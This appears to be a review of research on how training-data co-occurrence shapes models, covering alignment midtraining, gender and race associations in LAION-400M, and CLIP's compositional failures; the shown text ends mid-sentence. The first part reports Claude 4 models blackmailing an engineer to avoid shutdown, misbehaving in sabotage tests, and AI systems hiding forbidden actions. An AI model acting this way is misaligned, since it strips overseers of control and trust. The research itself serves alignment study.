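Two checks showed that the questions can detect misalignment. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. Models fine-tuned on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which tends to make models misbehave more broadly, also chose the misaligned action more often. Training on text about aligned AI did not protect models from the effects of this fine-tuning.

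Other results suggest that the effect is fairly narrow. The documents about aligned AI hardly changed the models' scores on the five main personality traits. Fiction with a virtuous AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, helped much less than the targeted documents. The researchers suspect that too much of the text in stories is plot and scenery, or that small models cannot apply low-stakes examples to high-stakes decisions.

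Model size is a further limitation. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-option questions are simplistic, but models this small cannot handle long tasks with tools. They trained several small models rather than a few large ones so that they could compare more kinds of data. They also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers use. OLMo 3 7B, which had that training but none of the synthetic documents, scored 15.2%, about the same as the post-trained models that had been trained on documents about aligned AI. The documents may therefore add less to a stronger training process.

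### Tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, is the closest thing to a replication. The researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI and another on the same number about misaligned AI. They gave a third copy neither set. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics, coding and other problems, without any safety training.

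On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. On five of seven tests of chat behaviour, however, the copies trained on documents about aligned and misaligned AI scored about the same. The aligned copy did better on a test of blackmail, and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the copy trained without these documents, so OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about the subject may have helped. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

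*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. They attribute this to safety training that had covered conversations but not agents with tools. In their account, the model therefore treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted the way an AI in such a story would be expected to. In a related scenario about sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI had a name other than Claude.

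Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, along with stories about AI characters who act well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The drop in blackmail suggests that fiction can help, at least in more capable models. But it doesn't prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, since good examples could help whatever the cause. They also don't know which features of the stories matter.

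Examples that explained the reasons for good behaviour worked better than examples that only showed it. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted similar temptations reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well.

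### How easily other training overrides the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then gave both copies 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice, much as a classifier can label ordinary cow photographs correctly by recognising either the cow or the grass. Any difference between the motives the two copies learned therefore had to come from the documents.

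When the motives conflicted, the charter-trained copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the other copy chose profit 92% of the time. Replacing just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut these figures to 13% and 46%. The charter-trained copy still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

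The documents also taught rules less well than examples did. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's rules out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules 53% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter and 19% of the time if it had not. It fully learned the rules shown in the examples in both cases. Most conditions had one training run, and the researchers note that leading companies may have better methods.

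The AI Futures Project, in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training matters far more than stories on the web. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about dangerous AI that Tice and colleagues used as a source of questions. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Hu at Anthropic. Documents claiming that Claude cheats on tasks made the model cheat more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

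Tice and colleagues found that this doesn't always happen, since much of the benefit of aligned documents survived. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. What a model learned in pretraining could therefore still affect its behaviour in situations that later training did not cover, which is how Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail.

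### Is the association spurious?

Some of the text that links AI to misbehaviour is accurate. Lindsey mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI models attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Other texts make reasoned predictions. The AI Futures Project expects training on difficult tasks to produce a drive for success and power. If that is right, models could become misaligned without being trained on text about misaligned AI.

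Whether the association between AI and misbehaviour is spurious depends on the task. In pretraining, a model has to predict text, and if a story introduces an AI that is about to be shut down, misbehaviour may well be the most likely continuation. An assistant, however, has to do what its developers and users intend. The misbehaviour of other AI systems is no reason for it to deceive a user, so for an assistant the association is spurious even when the text describes those systems accurately.

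The link between AI and misbehaviour also differs from the link between cows and grass. A model's predictions about cows have no effect on cows, but a model that predicts AI will misbehave, and acts accordingly, makes the prediction true of itself.

Co-occurrence counts may not distinguish harmful text about AI from helpful text. Tice and colleagues note that in many of their aligned documents, the AI considers a misaligned action before rejecting it. Words for AI and deception probably appear together often in both the aligned and the harmful documents, yet late in training the harmful set raised the misalignment rate to 73.5% and the aligned set lowered it to 0.9%. Deleting every document that mentions both AI and deception would therefore remove helpful examples along with harmful ones.

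## People in LAION-400M and gender bias in image models

Captions often leave out the gender and race of the people in a photograph. If captions with the word "robber" mostly accompany pictures of men, an image-text model can learn to associate men with robbery. Searching the captions for "man" won't reveal this pattern, so an auditor has to know the gender and race of the people in the pictures.

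In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (ICLR 2026), Girrbach and colleagues used software to label about 200 million people by perceived gender and race in a public set of 400 million captioned web images. They then measured which words accompany each group, and whether the links between words and gender reappear in models trained on such data.

### Earlier audits of LAION

The captions in LAION-400M are alt-texts, the descriptions that websites attach to images for people who cannot see them. The dataset's creators used CLIP to filter the image-caption pairs. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined the dataset soon after its release and found pornography, depictions of rape, racist slurs and hostile stereotypes.

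Most audits of the larger datasets that followed examined only samples or only the text. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12 million from LAION-2B-en, and found that hateful captions were more common in LAION-2B-en, the larger dataset. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) points out that the harm can be in the picture or in the text, so an audit may need several techniques. It also cites a finding that nearly 30% of LAION-2B-en consists of duplicates.

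In December 2023, LAION withdrew LAION-5B, which includes LAION-2B-en. Hong and colleagues recount that a researcher had found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. A cleaned version appeared in 2024.

### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach and colleagues first used an object detector to draw a box around each person it found, which produced 277 million boxes. On two datasets where people had drawn the boxes by hand, the detector found 98% and 95% of them, with only small differences between demographic groups. They left out boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, because gender labels for such small boxes often disagreed with human labels.

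To label gender, the researchers gave three million boxes to three models that can answer questions about images. Each model labeled a box "male", "female", "both" or "unclear". The researchers kept the cases on which all three models agreed, but relaxed this rule for some of the "both" images, which were rare. They then split a balanced selection of 100,000 images into training and test sets, trained a smaller classifier on the training set, and applied it to the whole dataset. The classifier matched 97% of the test labels, but the test set contains few of the ambiguous images on which the three models disagreed.

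Labeling race took an extra step. For each of seven categories, the researchers collected a million boxes from images whose captions contained a related word, such as the name of a country. They kept a box only if all three models chose the category that the caption suggested. This happened for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The resulting classifier was right on 87% of its test images.

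The researchers also compared the classifier's labels with human judgements, using kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and people and 0.654 between one person and another. The classifier agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither figure is high. Both people and the classifier tended to confuse some categories, including East Asian and Southeast Asian.

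About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. White people account for 28%, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. The classifier could not determine race for more than half of the boxes.

### Crime words

The researchers next searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "terrorist". They left out images with unclear or mixed groups and compared each group's share of the remaining images with its share of the dataset:

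Δ = (share of images with crime words / share of the dataset) − 1

Suppose Middle Eastern people appear in 5% of the images that clearly show one racial group. If crime words were unrelated to race, Middle Eastern people would appear in 500 of 10,000 such images with a crime word in the caption. If they actually appear in 1,530, then Δ = 1,530/500 − 1 = 2.06, an increase of 206%. The corresponding PMI is log₂ 3.06, or about 1.6 bits. The counts are invented, but the researchers measured the 206% increase.

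| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A small group's share can grow by a larger percentage than a big group's. Men could not have reached +206%, because a group that makes up half of the images can at most double its share, an increase of 100%. If men started at 50%, an increase of 57% would take them to 79%.

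A person pictured with a crime word in the caption may be a victim, a police officer or an actor in a crime film rather than a criminal. Some words on the list, such as "battery", "warrant" and "conviction", also have meanings unrelated to crime, although the researchers had removed other words that did not clearly refer to it. These problems weaken the figures as evidence about the people pictured, but they have less effect on what a model could learn from the data, because CLIP learns from the pairing of image and caption whatever the person's role.

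### Sentiment and topics

Captions of pictures of men were also more negative. The researchers scored them with VADER, a program that rates a text's sentiment using a word list and a few rules. Excluding neutral captions, 33% of captions for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%. Crime words tend to be negative, so this finding partly overlaps with the previous one.

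A sentiment classifier trained on examples also rated captions of women's pictures as more positive than captions of men's. However, captions of women's pictures scored higher for hate speech. The hate-speech detector was designed to find abuse of women and immigrants, and many of the captions it flagged were pornographic. Captions can therefore be positive on average even when a minority of them are abusive.

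To find themes without a predefined list, the researchers had a model describe each person. They used sparse autoencoders to sort the descriptions into topics and computed the PMI between each topic and each group. The table gives the researchers' summaries of some of the strongest associations.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, American football, assault and injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
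| East Asian | comics, video games, martial arts | comics, Chinese culture, dolls |
| Latino | bull and horse riding, luxury cars, football | nutrition, women's rights, culture |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, the military | Islam, archaeology, data protection |
| South Asian | kabaddi, cricket, Indian religions | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, work | markets, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
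| White | ice hockey, ageing, motor racing | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

Girrbach and colleagues note that general subjects such as ageing and pregnancy are associated with White people in LAION-400M, which fits earlier evidence that White people are the default in the dataset.

The topic names are not always reliable, because a program matched them to the descriptions by similarity. "Java (programming language)" appeared for Southeast Asians because of the island of Java. For Black women, the full list includes "curling", "hoop (rhythmic gymnastics)" and "rings (artistic gymnastics)". The descriptions may well have mentioned curly hair and hoop earrings, and if so, the association with gymnastics is an error.

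### Do the labels contain the labelling models' own biases?

The models that supplied the labels also learned from web data, so stereotypes in that data may bias their labels. If a model tends to label a person in a hard hat as a man, its labels will exaggerate the link between men and building sites. The race classifier learned "Middle Eastern" from pictures whose captions mention countries such as Iraq and Syria, so it may rely on clothing or surroundings common in war photography. It would then label too many people in such photographs as Middle Eastern, and these errors would account for some of the 206%.

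Girrbach and colleagues reply that they measure perceived identity, not how people identify themselves. On this view, a classifier is correct when it agrees with people's judgements, even if those judgements are prejudiced. They also used three models with different training data so that no single model's errors would decide a label. They acknowledge that errors remain and that labelling at this scale can make a subjective judgement look like a fact.

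This is a reasonable defence for a study of what models learn, since a model also has only appearances to learn from. But agreement with people does not rule out the problem with war photographs, because people may rely on the same clothing and surroundings. A better test would be to edit the background or clothes and see whether the label changes.

In a more recent audit, *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) tried to download about a million images from the cleaned dataset. Fewer than half were still available, and these contained 79,902 usable faces. One tool classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and another more than 70%. The sampling error was only about half a percentage point, so the choice of tool accounts for almost all of the gap.

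Both tools found that men outnumbered women and that the women tended to be younger. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also measured how facial expressions relate to gender, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 the strongest possible. The score was 0.42 for men and anger, and 0.19 for women and happiness. A single program identified the expressions, and it was right only 66% of the time on its own test set. If it tends to mislabel men's faces as angry, an association between men and anger would appear even if the dataset had none.

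### From the dataset to CLIP and Stable Diffusion

Girrbach and colleagues used the gender labels to test whether models reproduce the associations in the captions. They took social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two published lists. They excluded categories that appeared in fewer than 100 captions, which left 2,261 from the larger list and 356 from the smaller.

For each category, they took the images with that word in the caption and kept those that showed only women or only men. The share of women among these images is the bias in the data. For CLIP, they compared the text of the category with pictures of women and of men:

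d = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / standard deviation of all the similarities

Suppose the text "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.25 to the pictures of women and 0.23 to those of men, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then d = 1, so "nurse" is closer to the pictures of women by one standard deviation. A negative d means that a category is closer to the pictures of men.

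The researchers also tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from a written prompt. For each of 3,710 categories, they had each version generate pictures until 100 clearly showed one man or one woman, or until it had made 500 attempts. The study used 742,000 generated images. For these models, the researchers measured bias as the share of women in the pictures.

A straight line fitted the relationship between data and models well. For CLIP, R², the share of the variation between categories that the line accounts for, was 0.71 when the comparison pictures came from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of pictures. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. The pattern held for twelve CLIP models, although the fit was weaker for the smaller list, which has more general adjectives.

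This is much clearer evidence of a link between co-occurrence and bias than the correlations Yahia and colleagues found for language models. It also shows that the effect extends far beyond a few well-known occupations.

### What the fit means

Girrbach and colleagues say that co-occurrence predicts 60% to 70% of the gender bias in the models. More precisely, it predicts 60% to 70% of the differences in bias between categories. If a generator drew women 20 percentage points less often than they appear in the data in every category, R² would be 1, even though the generator had added a large bias of its own.

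Categories with equal numbers of men and women in the data tended to be closer to men in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion generated mostly men for many categories in which women were the majority. A good fit can therefore occur alongside a general bias toward men, which the fit does not measure.

The fit also does not prove that changing the captions would change the models. Unlike Tice and colleagues, who did this with text about AI, the researchers did not train any model on an edited dataset. Words that appear with men also differ in other ways from words that appear with women, and a model may respond to those differences. The evidence for Stable Diffusion is less direct because it learned from parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers assume is similar to LAION-400M. It also interprets prompts with a part of OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is not public.

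Dominguez-Catena and colleagues warn that imbalances in a dataset do not translate directly into model bias. They cite work on recognising facial expressions in which the number of people from each group had only a modest effect on the models, while associations between groups and expressions had a strong effect. The transfer test concerns associations of this kind, so the warning need not contradict the good fit.

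### Indirect co-occurrence

Some of the remaining 30% to 40% may come from words linked to gender only through other words. For example, "scaffolder" may appear with few pictures of people. But if it often appears with "hard hat", and hard hats appear mostly with men, a model could still associate scaffolders with men. Similarly, the months kept their order without direct pairs in the experiment by Karkada and colleagues.

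Girrbach and colleagues consider this the most promising explanation to pursue, but they did not test it. One test would be to add part of each word's association with gender to that of the words it appears with, and see whether the predictions improve.

Chance explains part of the remaining variation. A share of women estimated from 100 images has a standard error of up to five percentage points, which applies to the rarest categories in the data and to every category in the generated pictures. Nonlinearity seems to explain little, since fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points.

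### Does training amplify the bias?

The researchers suspect that Stable Diffusion pushes categories towards the extremes, so that a majority of men in the data becomes a larger majority in the pictures. An earlier study shows that much of this apparent amplification can come from the comparison itself. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied 62 occupations, with 500 generated images for each of four prompts. They measured how much further from an even split the generated images were than the training images:

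Amplification = |% women generated − 50| − |% women in training − 50|

Women made up 25% of engineers in the training images but 10% in the generated ones. The distance from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 percentage points, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification across all the occupations was 12.57 points.

But captions often mention a person's gender, while the prompts in such tests do not. People also mention gender more often when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics indicated their gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The share of men is therefore higher among mechanics whose captions don't mention gender than among all mechanics in the data. Among engineers whose captions did not mention gender, only 10% were women, the same share as in the model's images.

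Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
| Original captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

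The last figure is a lower limit, since many of those captions specified a gender. For captions that did not, the amplification was 2.05 points. The model therefore mostly reproduced the gender ratios in its training data when prompts resembled its training captions.

However, the study excluded occupations that leaned towards one gender in the data and the other in the output. Girrbach and colleagues later found many categories that leaned towards women in the data and men in the output, so the average may understate how far the model departs from its data.

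Their own transfer test has the opposite problem, because it compares all captions that contain a category, including those that state the person's gender, with prompts that don't, such as "A picture of a mechanic". Counting only captions without gender words could remove some of the apparent push towards the extremes. It would also be a simple way to find out how much of the unexplained variation comes from this mismatch.

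### The missing link for race

The largest association in the audit is between Middle Eastern people and crime words, but the transfer test does not show that models learn it. Girrbach and colleagues got inconclusive results when they ran the test for race, because too few images in the social categories showed people who were not White.

Even for gender, the evidence on crime is less complete than the overall fit suggests. Of 59 crime words, all but "felony" leaned towards men in both the data and CLIP. But the words that leaned most towards men in the data were only slightly more likely to do so in CLIP. The data seems to predict the general direction of the bias well, but the differences between similar words poorly.

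Other research shows that CLIP models associate race with crime. In a 2024 study by Birhane and colleagues, which Girrbach and colleagues review, some large models became 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals, and 69% more likely to label Latino men as criminals, when their training data grew from LAION-400M to LAION-2B. In some smaller models, the same change made these labels less likely. The composition of the data is unlikely to be the only cause, since its effect depends on the size of the model.

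### Newer image generators

The two versions of Stable Diffusion in the transfer test date from 2022. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of the model with American employment statistics. On average, women's share of the people shown was 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of workers in the same occupations, and the gap was largest for occupations with nearly equal numbers of men and women. SDXL was more skewed than both the older version 1.5 and the newer version 3 Medium.

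*BAFIS* (2026) makes a similar comparison with German statistics and finds no such increase. In technical and engineering jobs, all but one of the models showed a smaller majority of men than the official figures. Both results can be right, because the countries, prompts and job categories differ. Neither comparison shows whether a model amplifies the gender imbalance in its training data, since that imbalance may already differ from the one in the workforce.

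Counting women also doesn't measure how a model shows them. *Strike a POSE* (2026) examines pictures generated from prompts that specify the person's gender. Men still tended to be shown doing their jobs, while women tended to be shown posing for the camera. This difference comes from the picture's layout, which forms in the first steps of generation. When the researchers made the model average its predictions for a man and a woman during those steps, then follow the prompt as usual, the gap in layout shrank by 79% to 97%. At least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender.

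## Objects that rarely appear together in captions

An image-text model may recognise both rifles and muffins but still fail on a picture of a muffin balanced on a rifle, because hardly any captions mention the two together. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested whether CLIP has this weakness. They measured how often objects appear together in the captions of LAION-400M, the dataset in which Girrbach and colleagues measured associations with gender and race. CLIP recognised an object less often when the other object in the picture rarely shared a caption with it. When shown the rifle with the muffin, for example, it answered "Dutch oven".

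### Separating pairs from single objects

Researchers already knew that CLIP does better on objects that are common in its training data. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 4,029 concepts, ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in the concept's frequency in the training data. To test whether common concepts simply had more training images that closely resembled the test images, the researchers removed the 50 million most similar images from a set of 200 million. They found the same pattern in models trained on the rest.

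Raw counts of how often two objects share a caption are hard to interpret. A pair may be rare only because one of its objects is rare, and CLIP would then do badly on that object whatever it appeared with. Qu and Xie instead used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the number of captions two objects share with the number expected by chance.

Suppose that "broom", "dustpan" and "trumpet" each appear in 200,000 of 400 million captions, and "woman" appears in 40 million. The counts are invented.

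| Pair | Expected together by chance | Actually together | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| broom, dustpan | 100 | 6,400 | 6 bits |
| broom, trumpet | 100 | 25 | −2 bits |
| woman, trumpet | 20,000 | 10,000 | −1 bit |

CLIP would recognise a broom equally often next to a dustpan and next to a trumpet if only the frequency of each object mattered. "Woman" and "trumpet" share more captions than "broom" and "dustpan", but they have a low PMI because they appear together only half as often as they would by chance.

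For the real counts, the researchers reduced words to their dictionary forms and kept the 21,718 that occurred more than 10,000 times. The PMIs in their examples are all negative, such as −19.1 for "speaker" and "cable", because their formula divides by the number of different words rather than the number of captions. This shifts every value by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of the pairs.

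PMI does not fully control for word frequency. A pair can have a very low PMI only if both words are common enough that they would often appear together by chance. Since CLIP tends to do better on common objects, this should weaken the effect that Qu and Xie found.

### Generated pictures

Each of the 200,000 test pairs combined a word for one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with a word for something else visible. A language model wrote a caption containing both words, and the image generator Flux.1-dev generated an image from it. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M then classified each image into one of the 1,000 categories.

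CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points higher on the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. For example, it recognised a music speaker with a cable around its base but mistook one with melting butter on it for a joystick. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. When the researchers averaged the PMI over all the pairs of words in each caption, the correlation was 0.99 and the gap was 18 points.

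The correlation of 0.97 must be between PMI and CLIP's average accuracy on groups of pictures, because a single answer is either right or wrong. For single pictures, a 14-point gap in accuracy corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.1, so PMI does not come close to determining whether CLIP gets a particular picture right.

The generator is a weak point of this test because it also learned from existing images and may draw unusual combinations badly. *DOS* (2025) attributes some failures of image generators to their training data, where objects usually seen against different backgrounds rarely appear in the same caption. If Flux draws a misshapen rifle under the muffin, the mistake may be due to Flux rather than CLIP. Qu and Xie found the pictures realistic even for unusual pairs, but they acknowledge the risk.

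### Edited photographs

Their second test avoids most of this problem. For each category, the researchers chose objects with a range of PMIs and had Flux draw each one alone on a white background. They then cut out each object and pasted it at a random place on an ImageNet photograph, at no more than a tenth of the photograph's size. The gap was now 10 points and the correlation was 0.75.

This is the study's best evidence. The object CLIP has to name is real, and each category appears with both familiar and unfamiliar additions, so badly drawn objects or difficult photographs can't easily explain the gap. The pasted objects look out of place, but they do at every level of PMI. However, the study measures the gap only between edited photographs. Part of it may arise because a familiar addition helps CLIP, as a dustpan might help it recognize a broom, rather than because an unfamiliar one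 hurts.

Fine-tuning CLIP on such photographs reduced the gap from 10 points to 1 on new edited photographs. On the generated pictures, the results were about the same as after fine-tuning on unedited photographs. CLIP may have learned to ignore pasted objects without getting better at recognising objects in unusual combinations.

### Combinations that CLIP has never seen

A few months earlier, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. CLIP models matched captions to photographs, and photographs to captions, almost as well for combinations of objects that never occurred in their training data as for combinations that did. How often each individual object appeared in the training data predicted the models' success.

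Two differences in design may explain the disagreement. In Wiedemer's test, the caption names all the objects, so each one helps find the photograph. In the other study, the second object competes with the one CLIP has to name. Wiedemer and colleagues also counted a combination as new if no training example contained all its objects. A dog, a ball and an umbrella could therefore count as new even if each pair often appeared together.

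By this definition, 17% to 44% of the samples were new when the models searched with a caption, compared with 89% to 98% when they searched with a photograph. The researchers attribute the difference to background objects, which captions mention inconsistently.

Qu and Xie counted only words in captions, so a low count may reflect how people write rather than what their pictures show. Kamath and colleagues found that the instructions given to annotators affect how much usually omitted information they include in captions. Such omissions add noise to the PMIs, but noise would normally weaken a correlation with accuracy, not create one.

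Words with several meanings add more noise. Among the example pairs that Qu and Xie list from the generated pictures, "chart" and "pot pie" have the highest PMI. They matched each category to captions by the last word of its name, so the high value presumably comes from pie charts.

### Models that answer questions about images

Qu and Xie also tested LLaVA-1.5, which passes the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. They compared the public version, which uses OpenAI's CLIP, with a version built on a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The questions came from TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, and VQAv2, which is more general. For each question, they averaged the PMI over all pairs of words in the question and its correct answer. For example, the question "Who is wearing glasses?" and the answer "woman" give the words "wear", "glasses" and "woman".

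| Questions | CLIP trained by or on | Accuracy gap (points) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | LAION-400M | 15 | 0.70 |
| TextVQA | OpenAI | 10 | 0.76 |
| VQAv2, open-ended | LAION-400M | 15 | 0.62 |
| VQAv2, open-ended | OpenAI | 13 | 0.73 |
| VQAv2, yes or no | LAION-400M | 4 | 0.80 |

OpenAI has not published its training data, so all the PMIs come from LAION-400M. The similar results suggest that the same pairs are rare in both datasets.

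Qu and Xie attribute the gaps to CLIP, but the language model could also produce them. When the words of a question and its answer often go together, a model can guess the answer without the picture. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests models with the images removed. The models still averaged more than 95% on questions about ordinary pictures, but did much worse on questions about counterintuitive ones. Running LLaVA without images would show how much of its gap comes from guessing.

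LLaVA also answered "yes" more often when the words in a question had a high PMI, with a correlation of 0.77. Qu and Xie conclude that the model tends to answer "yes" regardless of the picture. But the correlation covers only questions whose correct answer was "yes", so it could also mean that LLaVA recognises familiar combinations better.

### Animals against unusual backgrounds

Earlier research had found a similar weakness with backgrounds, beginning with Beery and colleagues' 2018 study of cows and camera-trap images. Training on hundreds of millions of captioned images did not remove this weakness. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on the same birds against different backgrounds. CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water and 70.1% on land.

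In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in unedited photographs. They built the CounterAnimal test set from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then kept the 45 kinds of animal for which one CLIP model's accuracy clearly depended on the background.

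| Animal | Easier background | Accuracy | Harder background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | snow | 97.6% | grass | 70.9% |
| Flamingo | water | 79.7% | sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | sky | 87.8% | tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | earth | 56.9% | hand | 17.0% |

Choosing the photographs by a model's mistakes exaggerates that model's weakness. The model used to choose them was 30.2 points less accurate overall on the harder backgrounds, while the 20 other CLIP models were 9.4 to 24.2 points less accurate.

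The photographs with unusual backgrounds may also be harder for other reasons. A vulture in a tree has its wings folded and may be partly hidden. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey. The gap should have disappeared if backgrounds caused all of it, but it only fell from 15.0 points to 8.5.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by identifying which part of each picture drove CLIP's answer. They attributed 6.23% of its errors on the easier CounterAnimal photographs to the background, and 7.26% on the harder ones. Since CLIP got 32.1% of the easier and 46.6% of the harder photographs wrong, background errors account for only about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates. Most of the other errors were confusions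 between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. This method may miss cases in which the animal has more influence on CLIP's answer but the background still changes it.

Agarwal and colleagues controlled the background directly by using an image-editing model to place objects from 33 categories in 20 settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 24 points, but it barely changed for some categories and fell by more than 50 points for others. The editing may have damaged some of the objects, so this average probably overstates the background's effect as much as CounterAnimal does.

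### Larger and newer models

Larger CLIP models still do worse on unusual pairs than on common ones. Among four models trained on LAION-400M, the gap on Qu and Xie's generated pictures was 14.8 points for the smallest model and 13.4 for the largest. In LLaVA, replacing the smallest model with the largest reduced the gap on open-ended questions from 15.8 points to 14.0.

Model size seems to help more with backgrounds. Among the LAION-2B-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested, the drop on CounterAnimal was 24.2 points for the smallest and 10.6 for the largest. More training data alone did not reliably reduce the drop, but carefully filtered data did. *From What to How* (2025) also finds larger CLIP models more robust to misleading visual cues. But larger models are also better at telling similar animals apart, which would reduce the drop even if they relied on backgrounds just as much.

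The results of Agarwal and colleagues fit this explanation. On their pictures with edited backgrounds, a small OpenAI model got 47.9% right and a much larger model trained on LAION-2B got 61.6% right. Multiplying each model's error rate by the share of its errors due to the background shows that both models got about 7% of all pictures wrong because of the background.

Newer vision-language models have the same problem. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Qwen3-VL and two other models whether objects were present in a photograph. On 50 questions where any object present fitted the scene, such as a baseball bat on a baseball field, the models' F1 scores were between 96 and 100. When the researchers used the same photographs but asked about a present object that did not fit or an absent one that did, the scores fell to between 58 and 61, not far above the 50 expected from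 guessing.

Using the same photographs rules out editing artefacts, but the unexpected objects may be smaller or less visible, so Li and colleagues compared objects of similar size in a larger test. GPT-5 found 84% of large objects in unexpected settings, compared with 94% in an ordinary test. The difference for small objects was also about 10 points. On the larger test's 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 78.6 and Qwen3-VL 79.6, so the 50 hand-picked questions overstate the problem.

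Training Qwen3-VL on 600 questions of this kind raised its score to 82.8. Its score on a separate test of objects, their attributes and their relations also rose, from 87.5 to 90.5, so the benefit extended beyond the format of the training questions. In the larger test, however, the model still missed about 24% of the objects present.

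## Finding unexpected associations in image search: SPELUNKA

A test set such as CounterAnimal can only measure a weakness that somebody already suspects. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to look for associations that nobody has named in advance. It audits image search, in which an image-text model such as CLIP ranks pictures by how well they match a query. No picture of a face is the right answer to a query such as "good", so an auditor cannot count errors. SPELUNKA instead compares the highest-ranked pictures with the whole collection.

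### From captions to a score

The user chooses a collection of pictures, such as faces, and a query. BLIP, a captioning model, describes every picture, and Llama 3.1, a language model, lists the objects and descriptors in each caption. For example, it extracted "glasses", "suit" and "blurry background" from the caption of a man in a suit. A clustering program then merges terms with nearly the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television". The researchers drop any term that appears fewer than ten times.

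Next, the model under audit ranks the pictures for the query. Each term gets a score:

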